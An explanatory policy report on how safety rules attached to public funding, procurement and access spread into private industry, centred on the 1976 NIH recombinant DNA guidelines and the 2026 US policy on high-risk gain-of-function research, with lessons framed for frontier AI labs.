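# How safety norms spread from publicly funded research into private industry practice

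## What does it mean for a safety rule to spread from public money to private firms?

On June 23, 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules for gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms in the laboratory. NIH was the main funder of this research in the United States. It announced that the rules would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories to adopt them too (NIH 1976). The rules themselves did not bind a company spending its own money, but Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that most industries had decided to comply anyway.

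Governments often attach safety rules to the research they fund, the aircraft and software they buy, and the things they control that firms want to use. Norm transfer occurs when a firm adopts a safety practice, traceable to a public programme, in work that the programme's rules do not bind. This happens sometimes, but often the practice stops where the public money stops, or firms find a way around it. There are decades of experience with both outcomes in biotechnology, nuclear power and defence. Whether safety practices will spread beyond the work that public rules cover is now a question for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they earn and raise most of their money privately.

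### Three levers, and how they differ from a law

A funding condition is a rule that the recipient of a public grant must follow to receive or keep the money. The NIH rules of 1976 were an example. A current one is *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. It rules out federal support for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways.

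A procurement term is a requirement written into a government purchase. It can decide who is eligible to bid or give some bidders extra points. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, puts the value of US government contracts at over $760 billion a year.

An access condition is a rule attached to using something the government controls, such as nuclear fuel, a supercomputer, federal land or a place in a queue. In *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, US officials wrote that no statute gave the government power to make a private institution follow the NIH rules if it took no public money for gene splicing. The government could, however, process gene-splicing patents faster and ask applicants to certify in return that they complied, "either in whole or in part."

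That answer shows how a condition differs from a law. A law binds everyone within its terms, including people who want nothing from the government, and breaking it brings a penalty. A condition binds only those who accept the government's offer, and the most the government can do to a firm is withdraw that offer. The strength of a condition therefore depends on how much the firm would lose by refusing it, which for an AI lab depends on how large its public contracts are relative to the rest of its revenue. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the 1976 rules, soon ran into this limit. He recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the rules to all such research in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, but none passed.

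### How far a condition reaches

Two funding conditions with identical safety requirements can cover very different amounts of work. Larkfield, a hypothetical biotechnology company, has ten research projects. A public grant pays for one, on a vaccine, and investors pay for the other nine. The grant requires an independent committee to review every hazardous experiment before it starts.

If the condition covers only one project, the committee reviews only the vaccine experiments. Larkfield's scientists could run the same experiment in the next room with investors' money and no review. The National Science Foundation's *Grant Policy Manual* took this narrow approach when the foundation adopted the NIH rules, applying them only to research that used the foundation's grant funds.

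An institution-wide condition covers all of a recipient's relevant work, including work paid for privately. NIH's rules at first covered only NIH-supported research and later took this wider form. According to training slides from the University of Oregon, the rules apply to all recombinant DNA research "conducted at or sponsored by" an institution that receives any NIH support for such research. Under this wider form, all ten Larkfield projects go to the committee, and so does an experiment that Larkfield pays an outside laboratory to run.

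Purchasing rules can be just as broad. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) studied Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to make active efforts to recruit minority workers. Its detailed requirements applied to firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more, and they covered every site the firm owned, including those that did no work on the contract. Covered firms employed about a quarter of the US workforce. The 2026 biology policy extends less far beyond the grant. It will require institutions that take federal life sciences money to monitor certain research that the government does not fund, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow.

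Flow-down extends a rule along the supply chain through a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. If Larkfield bought synthetic DNA from a small supplier that had never dealt with a government agency, it would have to include the review requirement in its purchase order. The hiring rule that Miller studied also applied to subcontractors whose subcontracts were large enough.

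A funder can also require firms to meet a condition before they compete for money. Larkfield would then need its committee a year before it won any grant, and rivals that applied and lost would need one too. The US Defense Department proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity, with inspections of suppliers before any contract award. Suppliers and government agencies objected to the burden, and Schoemaker describes how the department then retreated to a lighter scheme.

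The scope of a funding condition determines what counts as spread, as well as which projects are covered. Suppose Larkfield's committee reviews all ten projects. Nine of those reviews are norm transfer if the condition covers only the funded project, but ordinary compliance if it covers the whole institution. An observer who did not read the grant terms could easily mistake one for the other. An institution-wide condition also gives Larkfield a reason to move its nine private projects into a sister company that takes no public money, leaving the vaccine project behind. This would be evasion, which means keeping the benefit of public money, or the freedom to do the work, while avoiding the practice the rule was meant to secure.

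### How a rule travels past its scope

The standard account of why organisations copy one another comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, describes three processes that make organisations in a field more alike: compulsion ("coercive"), imitation ("mimetic") and shared professional training ("normative").

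Anyone a firm depends on can compel it to follow a rule, and the state is only the most obvious example. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of this research, lists accounting practices that an organisation must adopt to be eligible for state grants, and quality certificates that it needs to become a supplier. Dependence can also create pressure without a written rule. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of DiMaggio and Powell's cases, in which the New York public television station WNET relied on government funding and felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. A safety rule spreads beyond its original scope in this way when another powerful party adopts it. If Larkfield's largest customer refuses to buy from laboratories without a review committee, Larkfield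 will set one up for the nine private projects.

Firms imitate each other mostly when they are uncertain. A firm that cannot tell which precautions are adequate looks at what a respected firm does. Firms are fairly selective about whom they imitate. In one study in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, an elite bank copied highly prestigious firms and the firms from which it had recruited its executives.

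A safety rule can spread through professional training. People who learned a practice in one place carry it to the next, and come to see it as how competent people work. NIH used this to some extent in 1976, when it planned to ask scientific journals to request a description of containment procedures from anyone reporting gene-splicing work. The request would apply to company scientists who wanted to publish as well as university ones.

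In the lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) restated that the theory's three processes operate in well-structured fields, and that where firms compete fiercely on performance, the competition itself makes them alike. On that reading, the three processes should explain least in a young industry whose firms are racing each other. The evidence is also thinner than the theory's fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that only a few studies had tested whether organisations in a field grow alike, and the answer can depend on the measure used. Researchers studying UK public organisations found a lot of similarity when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less convergence on common practices in the same organisations. The three processes are best treated as candidate explanations to check in each case.

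A firm may also apply a public safety rule to its commercial products to avoid the cost of running two product lines. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses why companies sometimes follow European Union rules in countries that do not require it. Maintaining both a compliant and a non-compliant product means paying some costs twice, so a single compliant product can be cheaper. The report concerns laws, but the same reasoning applies to a procurement term. Where a second version is cheap, however, a firm will build a separate product line that meets the government's requirements and leave its commercial line unchanged. Schoemaker writes that companies often pass government requirements on to the commercial side of their business, but how often they do so has to be measured.

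Firms may also follow safety rules to forestall legislation. The gene-splicing bills of the late 1970s included heavy penalties, and a 1980 bill would have required those outside the NIH rules to notify the health secretary of their genetic engineering work. Such bills gave companies a clear reason to follow the existing rules and be able to say so. This motive is hard to prove, since firms that comply out of conviction look the same from outside as those that comply out of calculation.

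*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) complements this account by describing how norms spread over time. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In its account, advocates first persuade a few leaders to adopt a norm. Once a critical mass has adopted it, the norm spreads rapidly by imitation, and eventually people stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states and suggest that the critical mass is rarely less than a third of them, but that fraction may not hold for firms.

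### Telling norm transfer from its lookalikes

The first question about any claim that a public rule changed private industry is whether conduct changed or only paperwork. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy while their actual work carries on separately, a gap that sociologists call decoupling. Larkfield, for example, might appoint a committee that meets twice a year and approves everything. Organisations that decouple have good reason to avoid inspection, so the strongest evidence comes from inspecting them directly. The weakest evidence is self-attestation, a firm's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. The Defense Department at first accepted such statements on cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit of nine contractors, which Schoemaker cites, found that they lacked many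 of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

The next step is to establish whether conduct changed outside the work the condition covers, which requires reading the condition's scope before counting anything. Firms' public explanations are also useful evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms leave a trail of justification, because people explain themselves when they depart from a standard they recognise. A firm that feels obliged to explain why it is not following a rule that never bound it has at least partly accepted that rule as a standard.

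Persistence after the condition ends is stronger evidence still, and the best measurement of it concerns hiring rather than safety. Using US data from 1978 to 2004, Miller followed workplaces as their parent firms gained and lost federal contracts. In the five years after a workplace first came under the hiring rule for contractors, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the workplace last appeared as a contractor, when the rule no longer applied. Preparation for future bids does not seem to explain the second rise, because former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and the effect was no stronger among those that did win. Miller's preferred explanation is that firms had invested in better ways of assessing applicants and saw no reason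 to stop using them, though he could not rule out others with the data. If that is right, the safety practices most likely to outlast a condition are those that are expensive to set up but cheap, or even profitable, to keep.

The result does not hold for every period. The US Census Bureau working paper *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* applied a method modelled on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that the rule had no effect on employment shares or hiring for any minority group.

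Something other than the public programme may explain the change. A law may have come into force, an accident may have frightened the whole industry, or customers may have started asking for the practice. A comparison with similar firms that had no public money helps if the practice could not easily have spread to them. Often there is no such group, and investigators must rely on dates, as the gene-splicing case shows. Johnson described industry's compliance as voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel private laboratories to follow the rules. Fredrickson dates the health secretary's move to have agencies use those powers to December 1978, when the revised rules were released. A company that adopted the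 rules in 1977 is therefore much better evidence of norm transfer than one that did so in 1980.

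## Why did biotech companies follow gene-splicing rules that did not bind them?

### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

Scientists who worked on gene splicing were the first to ask for limits on it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to join a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, an instructor on the course, feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes and telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg dropped it, but the worry returned in 1973 when other scientists began splicing genes in bacteria, as Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for a US bioethics commission. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments and asked NIH to set up a committee to write rules.

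Berg's committee also called for an international conference, which met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, most of them scientists. They recommended that most gene-splicing work go ahead with precautions. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day after the conference closed and agreed on draft rules by December. NIH held a public hearing, revised the draft and issued the rules in June 1976 as the NIH Guidelines.

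The Guidelines relied on two kinds of barrier, which Talbot, an NIH official, explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). One was physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory and had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. At P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory, and at P4, scientists handled everything through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

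Biological containment meant using organisms that would probably die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists altered K-12 so that, for instance, it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature or could not tolerate sunlight. They also had to send data on its survival to the RAC. The Guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment and banned some experiments.

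A local institutional biosafety committee oversaw the work at each university, and the RAC advised NIH on the rules and on experiments that needed national approval. The RAC began with 14 members, all scientists. The first major revision of the rules, in December 1978, expanded it to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required every local committee to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. A company could set up a local committee of this kind without anyone's permission.

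### From funded projects to whole institutions

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to see that all researchers followed the Guidelines, whoever funded their work. Ford responded by creating a committee of federal agencies. Fredrickson recalls that the agencies that funded research readily agreed to apply the Guidelines to the work they supported. The three main funders were NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, so a university scientist could no longer escape the rules by changing funder.

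The condition later widened to cover whole institutions, and today any federal money for gene-splicing research triggers it, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for this research, or require prior approval of every gene-splicing project there, according to the agency's *rDNA Compliance Reminder*. Individual scientists could also lose grants. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several after he broke the rules in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. These penalties did not threaten companies that had no grants.

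### What filled the gap when Congress did not act

In early 1977 a federal law covering companies looked inevitable. Talbot counts 16 bills that year, while Fredrickson's account has 12. More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. The bills that got furthest were Kennedy's S. 1217 in 1977 and H.R. 11192 in the House in 1978. Johnson reports that both completed full committee action but never reached the floor.

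Legislators disagreed over many provisions, including whether federal law should override stricter local rules. Kennedy wanted to hand regulation to an independent commission, and the major scientific organisations rallied to defeat it, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). The scientific case for the bills was also weakening. Participants at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Cook-Deegan adds that the RAC was already at work by then and that the first cloned genes had drawn attention to the benefits of gene splicing.

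NIH had meanwhile considered patents as another way to reach companies. Universities could own inventions they made with federal health grants, and could attach safety conditions when they licensed them to firms. Stanford and the University of California had already applied to patent a process for making recombinant DNA, which many future biotechnology companies would need. NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records that most of the industry representatives NIH consulted would accept this use of patents, though they had reservations about compulsory compliance and some saw it as a stopgap. NIH concluded that licences were not an adequate substitute for a law, but its report still ended with licence terms that would make following the containment standards a condition of using the inventions.

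In January 1980 NIH added a section called "Voluntary Compliance" to the Guidelines. It let companies register their experiments, ask what a rule meant, and have NIH certify new combinations of bacterium and vector, the small piece of DNA that carries a foreign gene into a cell. NIH would also check that a company's biosafety committee met the requirements. Companies that disclosed their plans to the government got set procedures for protecting their trade secrets.

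Companies that were not bound by the NIH Guidelines also submitted their production plans to NIH. Since 1978 the Guidelines had required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments with more than 10 litres of culture, which is a lot for most research laboratories but very little for a manufacturer. The companies planned to make human insulin, growth hormone, interferon and the hormone somatostatin in larger volumes. The RAC reviewed the plans and recommended approval, and NIH approved them. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) points out that work on insulin had begun before any federal guidelines for large-scale production existed. A company that wanted a recognised standard therefore had good reason to go to the RAC. NIH published containment recommendations for large-scale work in April 1980.

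Some towns and states passed laws requiring companies to follow the NIH Guidelines. In 1976, after a fight over a proposed Harvard laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It then appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the Guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland. In Cambridge and Boston today, anyone who does recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee, even without NIH money.

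Elsewhere, most compliance seems to have been voluntary. The National Library of Medicine's account that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply seems overstated. In December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration announced only that it intended to propose regulations, and Talbot still described companies' participation as voluntary in 1983. Four years later Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), wrote that registered companies generally complied voluntarily, though in some cases local governments or federal agencies required them to comply.

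### How many companies complied, and how well

By 1983, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees with NIH. By May 1987 there were 64, according to GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), which estimated that these were only about half of the companies doing gene-splicing research. GAO sent a questionnaire to the heads of all 312 registered committees and received replies from 56 of the 64 at companies and 205 of the 248 at institutions that had to comply.

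| Share of committees, as their heads reported | Companies (voluntary) | Public sector (compulsory) |
|---|---|---|
| Had adopted an emergency plan | 73% | 41% |
| Had a health surveillance programme for staff | 66% | 30% |
| Had adopted stricter rules than NIH's | 50% | 20% |
| Had raised containment above NIH's requirements | 36% | 19% |
| Encouraged open meetings | 0% | 9% |
| Thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing review went on without their knowledge | 26% | 35% |

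On most of these measures, the organizations that complied voluntarily did better than those that risked losing federal funding. But these are self-reports, and GAO found reason to doubt how much committee heads knew. It identified 25 universities where, in 1984, researchers had at least considered releasing engineered organisms within five years. At 16 of them, the committee head told GAO in 1987 that the committee had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years.

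Companies that registered voluntarily were also probably more careful than those that did not, and GAO had no data on how the unregistered half of the industry behaved. The figures are good evidence that several dozen companies took the Guidelines seriously, but they fall well short of supporting Johnson's 1982 statement that most industries had decided to comply.

By 2022, three companies together ran more than 1,000 biosafety committees for paying clients, Undark reported, and one of them charged about $6,000 a year. This business grew because of gene therapies and mRNA vaccines, whose developers and trial sites often need a committee's approval. Since these clients are mostly meeting a requirement, the figures are weak evidence of how many firms would set up committees voluntarily.

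### The companies' motives

The threat of legislation fits the timing best, since companies adopted the Guidelines while the bills were before Congress. Industry also had some influence over the Guidelines, because Fredrickson's staff met pharmaceutical firms while revising them in 1978. About ten years after Asilomar, Richard Mahoney of the chemical company Monsanto told a symposium that business could either help write the rules as a partner or be an adversary and get rules that made its job harder (National Academies, *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*). He was arguing for a policy, though, rather than explaining what companies had been thinking in 1977. Registrations also kept rising after the bills died, which is some evidence that the threat of legislation was not the whole explanation. However, a 1983 lawsuit over the release of engineered bacteria helped revive interest in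 Congress.

Companies also needed the consent of their neighbours. Cambridge had shown that a city council could halt work at two of the country's leading universities, and a young company with one laboratory would have found a six-month halt much harder to survive. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, told the same symposium that when the public loses trust in a regulator, the firms that depend on its decisions suffer most. In the GAO figures, none of the 50 company committees that answered the question encouraged open meetings, which suggests that companies wanted this trust without much public scrutiny. NIH's approval let a firm tell its neighbours that outsiders had checked its work, without opening its meetings to them.

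Liability probably mattered too, but there is little evidence for it. A company whose organism made someone ill would have had to explain to a court why it had ignored the only national standard. No case tested this. Talbot wrote in 1983 that ten years of experiments had shown no actual hazard.

The people who set up the companies had learned the rules in publicly funded laboratories. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), co-invented the standard gene-splicing technique and in 1976 co-founded Genentech, the first company to specialise in it. Genentech's first research contract was with Boyer's own university laboratory. Walter Gilbert of Harvard chaired the scientific advisory board of another start-up, Biogen. For such people, the Guidelines were already part of normal laboratory work. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists followed them at first because they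 worried about the hazards, and soon also because they saw that a breach could lose them the public's trust and endanger the whole field. He says privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily.

No source separates these motives by comparing companies that had one of them with companies that did not. The evidence is strongest for the legislative threat and the shared workforce. Cost must also have mattered, because it was falling throughout the period.

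### Getting around the rules

The best-documented early breach happened at a university, in the race to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved pBR322, a new vector from Boyer's laboratory, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, heard about the approval by telephone, apparently took it to be enough, and used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. By Cook-Deegan's account, Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on February 4 that NIH had not certified the vector, yet he went on to confirm on March 2 that he had the gene. On March 19, after his department head spoke to NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with an older vector that NIH certified in April.

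UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach, which *Science* revealed on September 30. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action. Cook-Deegan calls the original breach inadvertent, which seems fair, but later events are less clear. In a later patent case, a federal judge cast doubt on the findings of the 1977 investigations and on statements to the Senate. An appeal was pending when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997. The vector turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it in July 1977. Cook-Deegan suggests that news of the breach that spring, while Congress was still keen to act, might have led to a stricter law.

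The race for human insulin in 1978 put more strain on the rules. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes three competing groups. Those at Harvard and UCSF worked from the natural gene, and the Guidelines required P4 containment for natural human DNA. Few laboratories had it, and most of those were military biological-warfare facilities. By then Biogen was paying for the work at Harvard and the drug company Eli Lilly for the work at UCSF, but private money did not free either group from the rules. Gilbert's team complied, at considerable inconvenience, by securing a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Ullrich went to a Lilly facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly laxer, which appears to have been more an attempt to find easier rules.

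Genentech avoided the problem by building the human gene from scratch, because the Guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA. The company needed only minimal precautions, worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco and won the race. It is debatable whether this was evasion. Genentech broke no rule, and it had other reasons to choose synthesis. Its partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles had cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks, and a firm that wanted a product did not need the biological insights the natural gene could offer. The exemption is also defensible on safety grounds, since a chemist knows exactly what a synthetic gene contains.

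The exemption would have been worth little to a company that planned to ignore the Guidelines. Genentech's choice of an exempt method is therefore weak evidence of evasion and some evidence that the rules influenced the company, although its first experiments took place partly in Boyer's university laboratory, which the rules did cover. The choice also shows how a safety rule can affect competition, since Genentech could work in a warehouse at home while its rivals went to Europe.

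NIH requires the committees to give their minutes to anyone who asks, and in 2004 Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, began requesting them. Undark reports that he wrote to 390 committees, while *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, a summary of the resulting survey in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, gives the number as 439. Fewer than 5% provided what the group considered adequate public oversight. Five San Diego companies had no committee, although their government grants for recombinant DNA work required one. Hammond also recalled that the committee at Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had not met in about ten years, if ever.

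Hammond, a campaigner, told Undark that the committees were "an absolute joke" and that oversight should be mandatory, with consequences for failure. When the Sunshine Project (2006) repeated its survey, it warned that it would file a formal complaint with NIH against any committee that did not reply. His method also measured openness more directly than safety, since a committee can review experiments well and still refuse to release its minutes. NIH and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules, according to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a news report reposted on a campaign site.

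Other researchers, however, found similar problems when they surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of those that replied were failing to train their members or were approving research without the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that experiments reached the committee. NIH has occasionally intervened, as when it made Virginia Tech's committee re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. But Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency did not audit committees because that was not its role as a funder.

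### Compliance with a shrinking rule

By the time the 51st company registered, the NIH Guidelines required much less. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment levels for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all gene-splicing studies. It lowered more requirements that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the Guidelines. That spring, two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, had proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. The RAC voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, but many experiments were already exempt. About ten years after Asilomar, nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies account. GAO estimated in 1987 that only about 16% of the research originally covered by the Guidelines still needed a committee's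 approval.

The claim that industry adopted the Guidelines therefore rests largely on years when they were easy to follow. They were burdensome mainly from 1976 to 1979, when few companies were doing this work. During that time, Lilly's researcher went to France, and the first company to produce insulin by gene splicing used a method that the rules did not cover. This record does not show how many firms would have accepted P4 containment for a decade. Nor can anyone say how much harm the rules prevented, because the feared hazards never appeared, even in work done outside the rules.

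The relaxation of the Guidelines also helps explain why firms kept following them. NIH revised them about every three months after 1978, in public and in response to evidence, so a company that thought a precaution was pointless could argue against it instead of ignoring it. Even so, by the mid-1980s several companies were bypassing the RAC and taking their proposals straight to the agencies that would regulate their products. Cook-Deegan knew of only two real breaches of the Guidelines, the one at UCSF and Cline's, and he thought there would probably have been more if the rules had been more burdensome or slower to change.

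## What governs dangerous biology done without public money?

Gain-of-function experiments change a microbe so that it can do something new. Most are harmless, but a few make a pathogen spread more easily, kill more often or resist treatment. The United States has overseen these mainly through conditions on public money, as it did with gene splicing in 1976. The policies it issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 all applied to government-funded research. NIH (2026) has proposed a draft replacement for the NIH Guidelines, and compliance would remain a condition of funding.

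For a long time, rules tied to public funding probably left out few American experiments. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did the most worrying kind of work. Only a handful were in the United States, where NIH had historically paid for it, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). The estimate is hard to check for private work, because companies using their own money have had no general duty to disclose it.

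### A law for listed germs

No overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The service names one partial exception, the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress gave its current form in 2002, after the 2001 anthrax letters. Any laboratory that possesses, uses or transfers a listed germ or toxin must register with the government, whoever funds its work. It must also accept inspections and let the FBI vet the staff who have access, and breaking the rules can be a crime.

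If Larkfield, the hypothetical biotechnology company, wanted to study anthrax bacteria with its investors' money, it would have to register before the bacteria arrived. If it tried to make an unlisted virus more contagious, the programme would not apply at first, even though the result might be more dangerous than many listed agents. Regulators also control some experiments, and laboratories need their approval before making a listed agent resistant to certain drugs. In 2021 regulators listed some hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, but they can list only what they know about or can foresee.

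### What the July 2026 policy asks of institutions with federal money

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to write a new policy. The office took more than 14 months to produce the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is dated July 20. The White House released it on July 28, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

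The policy first bans federal funding for any experiment that could significantly harm society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. Four concern the agent itself: greater harmfulness, greater stability or transmissibility, a new range of hosts, and resistance to treatment or detection. Two concern its victims: weakened immunity or vaccine protection, and greater susceptibility among people, animals or plants. The seventh is re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent. The ban applies to any microbe or biological toxin that can cause disease or other serious harm, whereas the Select Agent rules cover only listed agents. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals.

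Before applying for a grant, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project might produce one of these outcomes. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. A single federal review body then recommends whether the project can go ahead, normally within 90 days. Each year that body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no such risk.

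An institution that violates the policy can immediately lose its current federal funding and be barred from life sciences money for up to five years. One scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. Grant and contract terms will also make compliance material to payment, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

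Even some supporters of tighter control doubt that scientists can tell in advance what the policy forbids. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, points out that about half of the 40 projects agencies suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Flagged projects stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Such uncertainty and delay make public money less attractive, and a scientist with a private backer could avoid both by turning it down.

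The policy partly addresses this. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research, including privately funded work, for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. Once a year it must report any such private work to its main federal funder in the life sciences. Larkfield's single vaccine grant would therefore require it to check its nine private projects too.

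But the policy does not clearly require Larkfield to stop a dangerous private project. Institutions are to adopt policies for "identifying and addressing" such research, but the policy does not define "addressing" and only encourages procedures for preventing and stopping the research. The public may not learn of the project either. The executive order had called for a public source of information on reported research, as far as the law and trade secrets allowed, but under the policy, agencies are to treat reports of private work as proprietary business information where appropriate.

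The executive order may have been meant to go further than this. It required agencies to put four terms into every life sciences grant and contract. One requires recipients to certify that they do not take part in or pay for "dangerous gain-of-function research or other life-science research in foreign countries" in breach of the order. If "in foreign countries" qualifies only "other life-science research", recipients could not do dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, with anyone's money. The July policy lists only the other three terms, but it keeps every provision of the order in force, so agencies could still add this one. Larkfield would then have to choose between its grant and the dangerous project, whereas the July policy on its own calls only for a report.

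### Institutions with no federal money

The policy "strongly encourage[s]" institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting." This warning matters to a start-up that hopes for a defence contract, but not to a company that never expects to apply for federal money. Because such a company has no duty to report, the government may never find out what it is doing. The policy also does not specify how an agency should judge a past failure or how long it should count.

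If Larkfield moved its private projects into a sister company that took no federal money, that company would have only this warning to consider, apart from the Select Agent rules, which would still apply because the policy leaves them intact.

The policy's drafters acknowledged the gap in the first footnote, writing that "additional statutory action is required" to stop US entities from conducting or funding any such research.

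Executive Order 14292 gave the science office 180 days, until November 1, 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal funding. By the same deadline, the office was to send the president a legislative proposal for any powers the government lacked. More than eight months after that deadline, the footnote in the July policy left the question to a working group of federal agencies, which "will" explore regulation, legislation or other actions. The footnote mentions no finished strategy or draft law, which suggests that the work was still at an early stage.

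The main gain-of-function bills in Congress would not cover privately funded research either. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, S. 854, would set up a board to review proposed federal funding for high-risk research. A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2, according to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*. The same committee had approved the bill by 8 to 1 in the previous Congress, but it never reached a vote on the Senate floor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*. Senator Roger Marshall's moratorium bill would halt federal grants. This focus on federal funding follows naturally from the political anger, much of which has been about taxpayers' money. Marshall attacked "unaccountable taxpayer-funded science" in his office's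 *Senator Marshall Introduces Legislation to Halt Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research*.

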